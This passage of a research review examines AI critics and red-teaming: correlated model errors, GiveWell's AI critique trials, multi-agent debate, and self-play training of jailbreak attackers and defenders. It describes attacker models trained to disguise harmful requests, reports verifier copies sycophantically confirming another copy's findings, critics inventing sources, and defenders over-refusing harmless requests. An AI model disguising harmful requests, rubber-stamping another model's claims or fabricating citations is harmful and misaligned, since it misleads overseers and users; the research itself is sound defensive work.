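Estimating fixed quantities avoids the problem of chance. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two estimates by the same model and 0.59 for estimates by different models. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families. As in Song's data, changing the model reduced the correlation but left much of it.

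Correlation also limits what a designer gains by adding more models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *c*, they are worth roughly this many independent votes:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time.

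Kohli estimated that difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 14% with a finer breakdown. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, and the items that divide people aren't necessarily the ones that confuse models. The "correct" answer was also the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

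### Whether newer models have converged

Most of these studies tested old models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from a standard test, they were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation was 0.60 on 300 pairs about safety. With three Gemini models added, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company (0.42 and 0.40 on the standard test). The errors of leading models and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07.

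Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlations among leading models. However, the researchers based difficulty on how well small open models did, which may be a poor measure of what is hard for the leading ones.

Wrong labels in the test could also account for some of this. Suppose that 3% of the labels are wrong and that every judge gives the truly correct answer on those items. All the judges are then marked wrong together. If each has a total error rate of 8% and the rest of its errors are independent, the correlation between any two judges' errors is about 0.36. Hossain and colleagues checked the effect of wrong labels only on the open models, whose error rates are so much higher that a few bad labels would barely affect their results.

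Other studies examine choices that have no right answer. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) asked models to rank the sentences of web documents by importance and compared the rankings with passages that readers had highlighted. A score of zero means no agreement beyond what sentence position and length would produce. Agreement was 0.040 between two human readers, 0.056 between two models from 2024, and 0.178 between two models from 2026. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 reached 0.203, about three quarters of GPT-5.4's agreement with itself on a second try.

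The rise may have little to do with date, because most of the 2024 models were open and none was a leading model, whereas most of the 2026 models were closed and half were leading models. Four later OpenAI models showed no steady increase, although their releases spanned only a few months. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compared one-word answers from 105 models, had the same problem. Newer models gave more conventional answers, but the trend was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared only models of the same tier.

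Models can also agree more because they make fewer mistakes. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) used models to measure features of text and found that newer models agreed more on one measure partly because they counted more accurately. Even so, two leading models had a correlation of only 0.61.

The best models probably share more of their remaining errors than weaker models do, but nobody has shown that newer models make more similar errors for any reason other than being more capable. Either way, a designer who uses the two strongest critics available will probably face this higher correlation.

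### From answers to open-ended criticism

Unlike a model taking a multiple-choice test, a critic reading a report has to decide what to examine, so it may overlook a wrong date that it would have corrected if asked directly. If two critics overlook things at random, their misses will be less correlated than the overlap in their factual beliefs would suggest. But if they agree about which sentences matter, they may neglect the same parts of the report.

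The format of a test can also create patterns in models' errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. The strongest pattern beyond overall skill came from a preference for particular answer letters, mostly in one small model. That preference would not affect a critic writing in its own words, because it has no answer letters to choose from.

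In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through eleven AI reviewing systems. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the eleven combined caught 93. Running the same model three times didn't turn up additional errors, so most of the gain apparently came from using different systems.

All eleven systems missed the same seven errors. If they had missed errors independently, there would have been only about a 1-in-65 chance that all eleven would miss even one of the same errors. All seven were omissions. For example, someone had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported every measure and every exclusion. No system asked about it, though a careful reviewer would want to know whether the researchers had left out inconvenient results.

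Litvak didn't measure false alarms. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper, and somebody would have to read them. A model matched the comments to the errors, with only some checks by hand.

Results from code review are less encouraging. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models as reviewers on 2,180 pieces of code written by AI agents, half of them correct and half wrong. Seven models, including all four Claude models, accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The other three, including GPT-6 Astra, were stricter but rejected 41–58% of the correct code. A strict reviewer and a lenient one would raise very different objections, so a designer might think their skills are complementary even if neither can reliably tell correct code from wrong code. These results apply to reviewers given the information provided in that test, and reviewers that could run the code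 might do much better.

### Choosing a second critic

These studies give no single value of *c* that a designer can reuse, but the designer can calculate it from the results of the pilot described earlier, both for the two models and for two runs of the same model. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share.

A second critic that misses fewer errors can be a better choice than one whose misses are less correlated with the first critic's. Suppose the first critic misses 60% of errors. A strong candidate misses 45%, with a correlation of 0.5, and a weak one misses 70%, with a correlation of 0.1. Pairing the first critic with the strong candidate would leave 39% of errors missed by both, compared with 44% for the weak candidate. Among Hossain and colleagues' judges, a mixed panel of eleven leading and open models was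 equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, and a panel of GPT, Claude and Grok to 1.4. But the three-model panel's majority vote was more accurate on the standard test, at 93.3% against 91.5%.

Changing the form of the work may also make shared errors slightly less common. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into precise specifications and compared the results. When both specifications in a pair were wrong, they had the same wrong meaning 25.2% of the time if they were in the same formal language and 21.9% of the time if they were in different ones. On a second set of tasks, the rates were 10.1% and 5.7%.

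Where the pilot shows that models miss the same errors, the designer should add a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement, such as running the code or searching the original sources. To find omissions, a person can check the work against a list of what it ought to contain. It also makes sense to have people read a sample of the passages that every critic approved, because the critics' reports don't include the errors they all missed.

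## Several roles played by one model

A team with only one good model can still set up several critics by running copies of it in different roles. One copy might read a report as a statistician and another as a field worker, while a third checks their findings.

### What a role changes

Assigning a role can change a copy's instructions, the material it reads, and when it does its work. It can't change the weights. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (2025) writes the first output of each copy in a discussion as

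*p*(*q*, *I*ⱼ)

where *p* is the model, *q* the question and *I*ⱼ the instructions for role *j*. In later rounds each copy also reads the previous round's replies, *O*, so its output becomes *p*(*q*, *O*, *I*ⱼ). If one model plays every role, *p* never changes.

Telling a copy of the model to act as a toxicologist does not teach it any toxicology. The role may still help it notice a wrong dose that it would otherwise have missed. But if the model learned the wrong dose in training, no role will reveal the error.

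In this field, the same term can refer to different models or to one model playing different roles. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* calls a debate "heterogeneous" if it uses different models, but also if it uses one model with sufficiently different personas. It is therefore worth checking which kind a claim about "diverse agents" refers to.

### GiveWell's two stages

GiveWell tested its red-teaming process between May and September 2025. In the first stage, ChatGPT searched the academic literature on a topic and wrote a 15-to-20-page overview. In the second, a critic received the overview, GiveWell's published report, and internal documents such as transcripts of calls with experts. GiveWell instructed the critic to think of 20 to 30 criticisms, check whether the report already covered each one, estimate its effect on cost-effectiveness, and pass on the best 15.

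The instructions also listed six categories to cover, including the quality of the evidence and problems with carrying out a programme, and suggested questions, such as what local people would say about why the programme won't work. GiveWell wrote the instructions by trial and error and doesn't know which parts helped.

The table shows how many criticisms GiveWell's researchers thought worth looking into.

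| Research area | Criticisms | Worth looking into | Of those, new to GiveWell | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 | Flood sediment may weaken chlorine |
| Treating acute malnutrition | about 25 | 2 | 1 | Children measured at their thinnest would regain some weight anyway |
| Syphilis screening | about 15 | 3 | 2 | Where syphilis is rare, rapid tests may give many false positives |
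| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 | Local parasites may differ from the strain the vaccine targets |
| Seasonal malaria drugs | three separate runs | 3 | 0 | Carers may not give the doses on days two and three |
| Bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 | Better housing may explain part of the fall in malaria |

Excluding the seasonal drugs, 14 of about 85 criticisms were useful, or 16%. This is in line with GiveWell's overall estimate of about 15%, which it later informally raised to around 30% for newer models. Each area took staff about 75 minutes, 15 to set up and 60 to review the output. GiveWell therefore found six new issues in a little over seven hours of work, not counting the time needed to investigate them.

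GiveWell had already thought of the other 11 issues but had not included them in the material it gave the critic. GiveWell took them as a sign that the method can find real problems. A reader objected that the model might have picked them up from GiveWell's other writing during training. Phillips, a researcher at GiveWell, replied that the issues weren't in GiveWell's public writing on those topics either.

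The useless criticisms had some typical faults. Besides the focus groups that never took place, the critic cited World Health Organization alerts about penicillin that GiveWell believes it invented. It lost track of context and attacked data sources that GiveWell's calculations don't use. It also made unsupported numerical claims, such as that a problem could reduce cost-effectiveness by 15–25%, perhaps because it couldn't work with GiveWell's large spreadsheets.

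One copy of the model had to invent the criticisms, check them and choose among them in the same session. Telling it to check for novelty reduced repetition but didn't eliminate it, and GiveWell found that AI was no help in filtering its own output.

The process worked best where there was published research that GiveWell had not yet read. Phillips thinks it was worth the time for syphilis but not for bed nets, which GiveWell had already studied thoroughly. This suggests that much of the value came from the literature overview, which gave the critic information that GiveWell's report lacked. An earlier version, which supplied only the published report, often produced repetitive or irrelevant criticisms. But GiveWell changed the instructions as well as the material, so the added material may not explain all of the difference.

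### A pipeline with six stages

An outside developer, Todd, in *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, blames these faults on the design of the process. He built a pipeline that splits the work among several roles:

1. A decomposer divides the research into narrow questions.
2. Investigators each take one question. Each gets a file stating what data GiveWell uses, what adjustments it has already made, and what not to re-examine.
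3. A verifier searches for evidence for and against each criticism.
4. A quantifier runs code on GiveWell's spreadsheet to see how much a criticism would change the result.
5. An adversarial pair argues over the criticisms that remain.
6. A synthesizer writes the report.

Each typical fault has its own remedy here. The files should keep investigators from attacking data that GiveWell doesn't use. The investigators propose problems without citing evidence, so they have less opportunity to invent sources. The verifier has to find real sources. The quantifier replaces guessed percentages with calculations.

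These ideas are sensible, but they depend heavily on information and tools. A single critic with the same files, a search engine and a working copy of the spreadsheet might provide many of the same benefits.

In the first run, on water chlorination, the investigators produced 31 criticisms. The verifier passed 30 and 28 survived the adversarial pair, so Todd reported that about 90% were useful, with no invented citations. He later reported 84% for water, 100% for bed nets and 82% for seasonal malaria drugs.

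These figures aren't comparable with GiveWell's 15–30%. GiveWell counted the criticisms that its own researchers thought worth looking into, whereas the pipeline's figure is the share of criticisms that passed its later stages. GiveWell's critic also filtered its criticisms, choosing the best 15 from a longer list, so all 15 would count as useful by the pipeline's measure. Todd acknowledges that a pass rate of about 90% may mean his filters are too permissive.

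The model also changed, from ChatGPT, which GiveWell had found more consistently useful than Claude or Gemini, to Claude. When a reader asked how Todd knew that the improvement didn't come from the model, he replied that any decent model would have given the same result, but he didn't report a test of this. He also had GiveWell's published criticisms and its account of what had gone wrong, so he could design the pipeline to address known faults. He reported the results himself, with no independent rating of the criticisms.

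A fair test would not cost much, since the water run cost about $30 in model fees. The same version of Claude could review the same material twice, once through the pipeline and once with a single prompt and the same tools. GiveWell's researchers could then rate the criticisms from both reviews, mixed together and unlabelled.

GiveWell at first decided against a system of several agents because it expected only marginal gains. In reply to Todd's post, Phillips wrote that GiveWell had since built one that performs better than its original process. Most of its agents represent red-teaming "personas", and a few control quality. He gave no figures, and GiveWell does not appear to have published an evaluation. Deng et al. (2026) also propose using personas in red-teaming, to represent different adversaries' perspectives.

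### Checkers that see the earlier verdict

A stage that passes 30 out of 31 criticisms may have received very good criticisms, or it may approve whatever it reads. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) describes a pilot in which the second explanation seems more likely. The pilot used a program, a tutorial and a presentation script from the earlier review experiments, with five planted errors in each. One copy of Claude Opus 4.6, the "worker", reviewed them and reported 15 findings. A second copy, the "verifier", read each finding with the worker's reasoning and could confirm or reject it. A third, the "director", made the final decision.

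The verifier confirmed all 15 findings and the director accepted them, so these two extra stages left the F1 score unchanged at 0.329. Since there were also 15 planted errors, that score implies that only about five findings were matches. The verifier therefore confirmed about ten findings that matched no planted error, though a few of those may have been real faults.

Song attributes this to sycophancy, meaning that the verifier went along with the worker's conclusion. Shared weights could also explain it, because a copy with the same standards might have reached the same verdicts on its own. The pilot can't separate these explanations, since it had no condition in which the verifier examined the work without the worker's argument. It also covered only three pieces of work.

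Still, withholding conclusions probably matters more than adding roles. Apart from chance, copies of one model differ only in what they read. A role may add a few sentences of instructions, but a finding from an earlier stage comes with a fluent argument for it, written by a model that tends to accept the same kinds of argument. If every stage reads that argument, giving the stages different roles does little to make their judgements independent.

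Another experiment complicates this advice. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) had new sessions of Claude review the usual 30 pieces a second time. Some second reviewers saw only the piece, some also saw the questions from the first review, and some saw the piece, the questions, and answers from a copy of Claude playing the author. The table gives averages per piece for the combined findings of both rounds. The F1 scores aren't comparable with those from the experiments described earlier, which used a different scoring program.

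| Review | Planted errors found | False alarms | Duplicates | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review only | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 0.376 |
| Second reviewer saw only the piece | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 0.263 |
| Second reviewer also saw the questions | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 0.293 |
| Second reviewer saw questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 0.303 |

The second reviewer that saw only the piece found the most errors but had the lowest F1, partly because the scoring counted duplicates against precision. A reviewer that hasn't seen the first one's findings will repeat some of them. With duplicates removed, the averages in the table give an F1 of about 0.35 for this reviewer and 0.37 for the one that saw questions and answers, which roughly halves the gap. A single review still has a higher F1, at about 0.41, because it raises fewer false alarms.

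In one early trial, three of a second reviewer's four new findings were criticisms of the author's answers rather than of the work, because the reviewer had seen the exchange. Song told later reviewers not to criticise the answers, but this reduced false alarms only slightly.

How much information a designer should withhold probably depends on the stage. Critics that search for faults don't need to see each other's lists, since a program or another model can merge duplicates afterwards. A checker needs to be told what to check, but it doesn't need the first critic's argument or confidence. If a critic flags the date of a trial in a report as wrong, the designer can ask the checker when the trial took place and compare the answers. The pipeline built for GiveWell's research does something similar by having the verifier look for its own evidence.

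Whatever the arrangement, the designer can test a checker by adding some criticisms known to be false and counting how many it rejects. If it confirms the false ones too, it isn't worth using.

### Debate with the same number of calls

In another arrangement, copies of a model debate as equals. Each answers a question, reads the others' answers, and may then revise its own. After a few rounds they vote. Early studies reported that such debates were more accurate than a single answer. But three copies debating for three rounds make nine calls to the model, so the natural comparison is a majority vote among nine independent answers, a method called self-consistency.

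Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, made this comparison with 23 small open models. The table gives average accuracy.

| Task | One answer | Debate, three copies for three rounds | Vote over nine answers | Same debate with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% | 90.0% |
| School mathematics | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| Academic questions | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 75.2% |
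| Common sense | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% | 73.9% |

Debate beat a single answer on three of the four tasks, but it never significantly beat the vote and was significantly worse than the vote on common sense. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because the copies repeatedly reread each other's answers.

Personas made debate worse. Ferreira and colleagues wanted to test whether debate works because the debaters vary, so they chose the personas in the table to be as distinct as possible. To find out whether the variety or the use of any persona caused the loss, they also tried sets of three nearly identical personas. Those did even more harm, reducing accuracy by 4 to 7 points on everything but arithmetic compared with debate without personas. The personas were deliberately strange, though, and included a "Zen master communicating in koans". A small model may well struggle to do arithmetic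 in that style, but that is weak evidence of what would happen if a leading model were told to read a report as a statistician.

Other studies had similar findings. In *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), ten copies of a small model debated for three rounds. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as having each copy revise its answer alone, and was no more accurate. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) examined nine studies of multi-agent systems. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer, but in 53 of these it showed no advantage over several independent answers.

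One study in that collection isolates the effect of discussion. Five copies of a model averaged 71.5% after a debate, compared with 67.0% for a single answer. A vote on the five answers they gave before the debate would have scored 74.7%. The debate took more computation than the vote and scored about 3 points lower.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a general reason not to expect much from such discussions. Let *Y* be the right answer, *X* the material that every copy receives, and *H* the transcript of their discussion. If no copy has any relevant evidence beyond *X*, then

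*I*(*Y*; *H* | *X*) = 0

where *I* measures how much *H* reveals about *Y* to an ideal reader who already has *X*. A real model doesn't extract everything from *X* at the first attempt, so discussion can still help it. But then the discussion is only a way to spend more computation, and it has to compete with other ways, such as asking again.

Discussion can even do harm. Suppose that in each round a wrong copy has probability *u* of switching to the right answer, and a right copy has probability *v* of switching to a wrong one. Accuracy then moves towards

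*u* / (*u* + *v*)

With *u* at 30% and *v* at 10%, this is 75%, so copies that start at 60% accuracy will improve and copies that start at 85% will get worse. The model is simplified, since the chance of switching actually depends on how many others agree, but it helps explain why debate can look good on hard questions and bad on easy ones.

The formula for *I* suggests giving each copy different evidence, so that each has information the others lack. This doesn't guarantee better results either. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi split the evidence for a four-option question among copies of an open model, the debating copies scored below chance.

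*Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) recommends mixing different models. In Song's summary, this was the only change that consistently improved debate in that study. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, however, the study didn't report matched tokens or cost.

Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine independent answers from the same models, using the same number of calls for both. Debate scored 88.4% and the vote 89.4%, a small but statistically significant difference. Voting did better even though mixed teams corrected themselves more often than copies of one model, overturning 64% of wrong first-round majorities compared with 43%. Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange of answers, so a designer who still wants a debate can probably stop after one exchange.

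These experiments measured the accuracy of one final answer, whereas a red team wants a list of faults. Voting would be a poor way to combine these lists, because a fault that only one critic notices may be the most valuable finding. The equivalent baseline for red-teaming is merging the findings of several independent reviews, and a debate between critics should beat that baseline before anyone adopts it.

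### Assigned and sincere dissent

Organisations have long appointed a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the group's view whether or not they disagree with it. Telling a model to attack its own work is much the same. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that people produced more and better solutions when they heard from someone who sincerely held a minority view than when they heard from a devil's advocate. Related experiments by Nemeth and colleagues suggested that a devil's advocate can even lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

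The experiments can't establish that a copy told to object is a devil's advocate while a different model is a sincere dissenter. They measured how dissent affected the thinking of the people who heard it, and those people may have reacted to the dissenter's courage or conviction. A red team, however, usually cares about whether the objections are correct. It is also unclear what would make a model's objection sincere, since another developer's model also objects because it was instructed to.

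The finding may apply better to the people who read the criticisms. A researcher who knows that a model was told to produce 15 objections has some reason to take each one less seriously, and may dismiss a good one along with the rest.

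## Training attacker and defender: shared or separate weights

Unlike assigning a role, training changes a model's weights, and it can make the model better at attacking or defending. A designer who wants both a stronger attacker and a more robust defender can train them together, but must then decide whether the two should share weights.

Training the attacker and defender together is meant to fix a weakness of earlier attackers. The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained faced a fixed target, so it could keep asking about invisibility for as long as that worked. If the target had learned to handle those questions, the attacker would have had to look for a different attack.

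### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train a single model to play both sides. They call the method Self-RedTeam. A round has five steps:

1. The model receives the attacker's instructions and a seed request. Half of the seeds are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files. The rest are harmless but similar in form, such as a request for a program that reads public government files.
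2. The model reasons in private and writes a disguised version of the seed. A harmful request should stay harmful, and a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
3. The same model receives the defender's instructions and the disguised request, but not the attacker's reasoning. It reasons in private and replies.
4. A separate classifier, WildGuard, decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.
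5. The training program rewards both roles and updates the one set of weights.

Half of the seeds skip the attacker and go straight to the defender, so the defender also gets practice with plain requests.

The game is zero-sum. The defender gains points for a harmless reply and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses them for doing the opposite. The attacker gets the same score with the sign reversed, so it can win either by drawing out a harmful reply or by tricking the defender into refusing a harmless request. Outside the zero-sum score, both roles earn smaller rewards for keeping to the required format, and the attacker earns one for preserving the intent of the seed.

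Liu and colleagues scale rewards separately for each role, which they found critical for a single model to learn from opposite signals. They also mix in ordinary helpful conversations, because models trained on the game alone became worse at general conversation.

### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Let *V*(*A*, *D*) be the defender's average reward when the attacker uses strategy *A* and the defender uses strategy *D*. A pair of strategies (*A*\*, *D*\*) is a Nash equilibrium if neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy:

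*V*(*A*\*, *D*) ≤ *V*(*A*\*, *D*\*) ≤ *V*(*A*, *D*\*) for every *A* and *D*

Liu and colleagues prove that, at such an equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every prompt. They assume that an unsafe reply scores −1, a safe one scores 0 or more, and the defender can always refuse, which counts as safe. If the defender replied unsafely to some prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time, so at equilibrium the defender would score no more than −1. But the defender could do better by refusing everything, which scores at least 0, so the pair would not be an equilibrium.

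The proof is short and correct, but its guarantee of safe replies to every prompt is weaker than it seems. "Safe" means safe according to the classifier, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees training will reach an equilibrium. After training, their 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still gave harmful replies to 49% of the disguised harmful requests in a test called WildJailbreak, down from 86%.

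Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that the guarantee also covers only the average reward for each prompt. Suppose a helpful, safe reply scores 0.5 and a harmful one scores −1, and the defender answers a certain prompt harmfully one time in five. The average reward is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, which is still above zero. If the attacker never sends that prompt at equilibrium, the defender gains nothing by fixing the fault. Wen and colleagues therefore aim for a *subgame perfect* equilibrium, in which the defender gives a best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. This stricter condition rules out the occasional harmful reply, but they accept that finding such an equilibrium is generally impractical for language models, so their training only approximates it.

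### Refusing everything

La Malfa and colleagues object that the guarantee is compatible with a useless defender. Suppose that a refusal always scores 0, and that the attacker sends only prompts for which no other reply can be expected to score more. The attacker can't push a refusing defender below 0, so neither player can gain by changing its strategy. The pair is a Nash equilibrium in which the defender is perfectly safe but never helps anyone. An ideal defender, which refuses what it should and answers everything else as well as possible, also satisfies the theorem.

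This criticism of the theorem is right, but it applies less well to the game that Liu and colleagues actually trained on, where the defender loses points for refusing a harmless request. A quarter of the defender's prompts are harmless requests that the attacker never alters, so a defender that refused everything would keep losing points it could easily win.

Models can still refuse too often. When Liu and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B without private reasoning, the share of suspicious-looking but harmless requests it answered fell from 98% to 53%. The share was 85% with private reasoning, and 94% with both private reasoning and the added conversations.

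Two separate models playing the same game could settle into the same useless equilibrium, so the objection doesn't depend on shared weights. A designer worried about this equilibrium should look at the rewards and the mix of prompts.

### Interference between the roles

La Malfa and colleagues' other objection does concern shared weights. Let π be the model and *r* the defender's reward, so that the attacker's reward is −*r*. The expression ∇log π(*x*) is the direction in which to change the weights to make the text *x* more likely. Adding the updates for the two roles gives

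average of *r* × [∇log π(reply | prompt) − ∇log π(prompt)]

The first term trains the defender and the second trains the attacker.

This formula holds only if each role's update treats the other role's output as fixed. The same weights produce the prompt and the reply, so if each update were calculated through both, the defender's would be the gradient of *V* and the attacker's would be the gradient of −*V*. They would cancel, and the model would learn nothing. Self-RedTeam avoids this by crediting each role only for the text it wrote.

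If the defender resists an attack, *r* is positive, and the update makes the safe reply more likely and the failed prompt less likely. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the model therefore learns to avoid prompts it can already handle, and becomes self-consistent without finding stronger attacks. If the attack succeeds, *r* is negative, and the update makes the attack more likely and the unsafe reply less likely. They argue that these two changes conflict in the shared weights and leave the model mediocre in both roles.

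The first case doesn't count against sharing weights, because an attacker with its own weights also gets a negative reward for a failed prompt and learns to drop it.

The collision is a real difference, though its size and even its direction are uncertain. Call the defender's part of the update *g*ᴰ and the attacker's part *g*ᴬ. A small step of size η that trains only the defender changes the attacker's expected reward by about

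η × (*g*ᴬ · *g*ᴰ − |*g*ᴰ|²)

The second term comes from the defender's improvement and would be the same with separate weights. The first term exists only when the roles share weights, because the step then also changes how the attacker writes. This term can be negative or positive. The attacker gets worse if practice at refusing harmful requests also makes the model refuse to write attacks, but it may get better if that practice teaches the model which disguises are easy to see through.

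La Malfa and colleagues argue from the formula and don't report measuring this term during training. Wen and colleagues go further and call the conflict inevitable. But the conflict may be small in practice, because the two roles have different instructions and a large model can learn to behave quite differently under each.

### One adapter for each role

La Malfa and colleagues' remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the base model and trains a small adapter for each role. Where the base model has a large matrix of weights *W*, the adapted model uses

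*W* + *UV*

where *U* and *V* are much narrower matrices and are the only part that training changes. An adapter adds between 1% and 3% to the number of weights. A defender update can't alter the attacker's adapter, so the two roles affect each other only through the prompts and replies they exchange.

To compare attackers, La Malfa and colleagues gave each one 100 harmful requests to disguise. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply gave substantial harmful help. The table shows the share of requests for which the attack succeeded.

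| Attacker | Against the untrained base model, 3B | Same, 7B | Against the other method's defender, 3B | Same, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights (Self-RedTeam) | 18% | 9% | 6% | 6% |
| Separate adapters | 35% | 24% | 17% | 18% |

With 100 requests, differences of this size are unlikely to come from the chance selection of requests, but a second training run of either method might give a different result.

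The comparison against the base model is clearer because both attackers face the same opponent. In cross-play, shown in the last two columns, each attacker faces the defender that the other method produced. The shared-weight attacker might score lower there because it is weaker or because the adapter defender is stronger.

The adapter attackers may also have done better for reasons other than separate weights. According to GPT-5.4's analysis of the results, the shared-weight attacker at 3B often wrote advice about improving a prompt instead of the prompt itself, so some of the gap comes from unusable output. The adapter attackers also wrote much longer prompts, averaging 233 tokens at 3B and 251 at 7B, compared with 59 and 90 for the shared-weight attackers. La Malfa and colleagues think that length and varied wording were key to the attackers' success. A shared-weight attacker rewarded for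 longer prompts might close some of the gap, but they didn't test one.

Defender results depend on model size. The next table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, so lower is better. The last two rows are calculated from the share of requests that the models resisted.

| Test | 3B shared | 3B adapters | 7B shared | 7B adapters | 14B shared | 14B adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, disguised | 23.4% | 12.2% | 17.8% | 16.9% | 11.6% | 13.1% |
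| WildGuardTest, plain | 5.6% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| WildJailbreak | 88.5% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 75.6% | 66.1% | 70.6% |
| DAN | 60.3% | 32.0% | 42.3% | 38.3% | 46.7% | 44.6% |
| HarmBench | 15.6% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 15.6% | 5.6% | 9.3% |
| XSTest | 34.5% | 32.0% | 7.5% | 8.5% | 22.5% | 23.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 44.1% | 33.1% | 62.9% | 35.6% | 29.9% | 25.2% |

At 3B parameters, the adapters do better on all seven tests. At 7B the two methods are about even, and at 14B the shared-weight defender does better on five of the seven tests. If interference between the roles were the main problem with sharing weights, these results might mean that a larger model has more capacity to keep the roles separate.

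The two methods also differ in that Self-RedTeam retrains the whole model, while the adapter method leaves the base model unchanged. Retraining all of a small model can damage what it already knows. On five tests of reasoning and general knowledge, average accuracy at 3B fell from 74.5% to 67.1% with Self-RedTeam, but only to 73.8% with adapters. At 14B, neither method lowered accuracy. The 3B results may therefore reflect the effects of fully retraining a small model rather than of training it for two roles. Testing a single adapter trained for both roles would have helped to separate these explanations, but La Malfa and colleagues don't include one.

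They also claim that adapters cause fewer refusals of harmless requests, but the evidence is shaky. In one of their tables, the 7B adapter model answers 91.5% of the harmless requests in XSTest, slightly more than the base model. In their main table, it answers 88.4%, slightly less than Self-RedTeam's 88.8%.

Adapters can also fail badly. In one 7B run with larger adapters, the defender was fine after 50 training steps, but after 100 it failed on every disguised request in WildJailbreak and answered only 3% of the harmless requests in XSTest. A designer who uses this method should save the adapters often and test them before relying on them.

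### Two models trained against each other

Other projects train two models with separate weights, usually updating them in turn. MAGIC trains the defender on attacks from a fixed attacker, then fixes the defender and trains the attacker. Separate weights also let Wen and colleagues train the attacker alone before this process began. An ordinary Llama 3.1 8B often refused to rewrite harmful requests, so they trained the attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies, with reasoning written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

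MAGIC is hard to compare with Self-RedTeam because MAGIC's attacker gets lessons that Self-RedTeam's attacker does not. If MAGIC produces a better defender, the cause could be the separate weights or the lessons.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method called AdvGRPO. The attacker first trains alone, against GPT-4.1, and then together with a Qwen2.5-7B defender. The paper compares the result with Self-RedTeam and with AdvGame, a 2025 method that also uses two models. All the defenders started from the same base model. The first four columns of figures show how often harmful requests succeeded, and the last shows the share of harmless XSTest requests that the defender answered.

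| Training method | Weights | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | shared | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | separate | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | separate | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
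| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | separate | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

Every defender trained against a separate attacker beat Self-RedTeam on all four tests of harmful requests. This is the best evidence here for separate weights, but the methods also differ in their learning algorithms, training data, judges and attacker preparation. These differences matter. On WildJailbreak, the two methods that paired a separate 7B attacker with this defender are 23 points apart, while AdvGRPO and Self-RedTeam are only 9 points apart.

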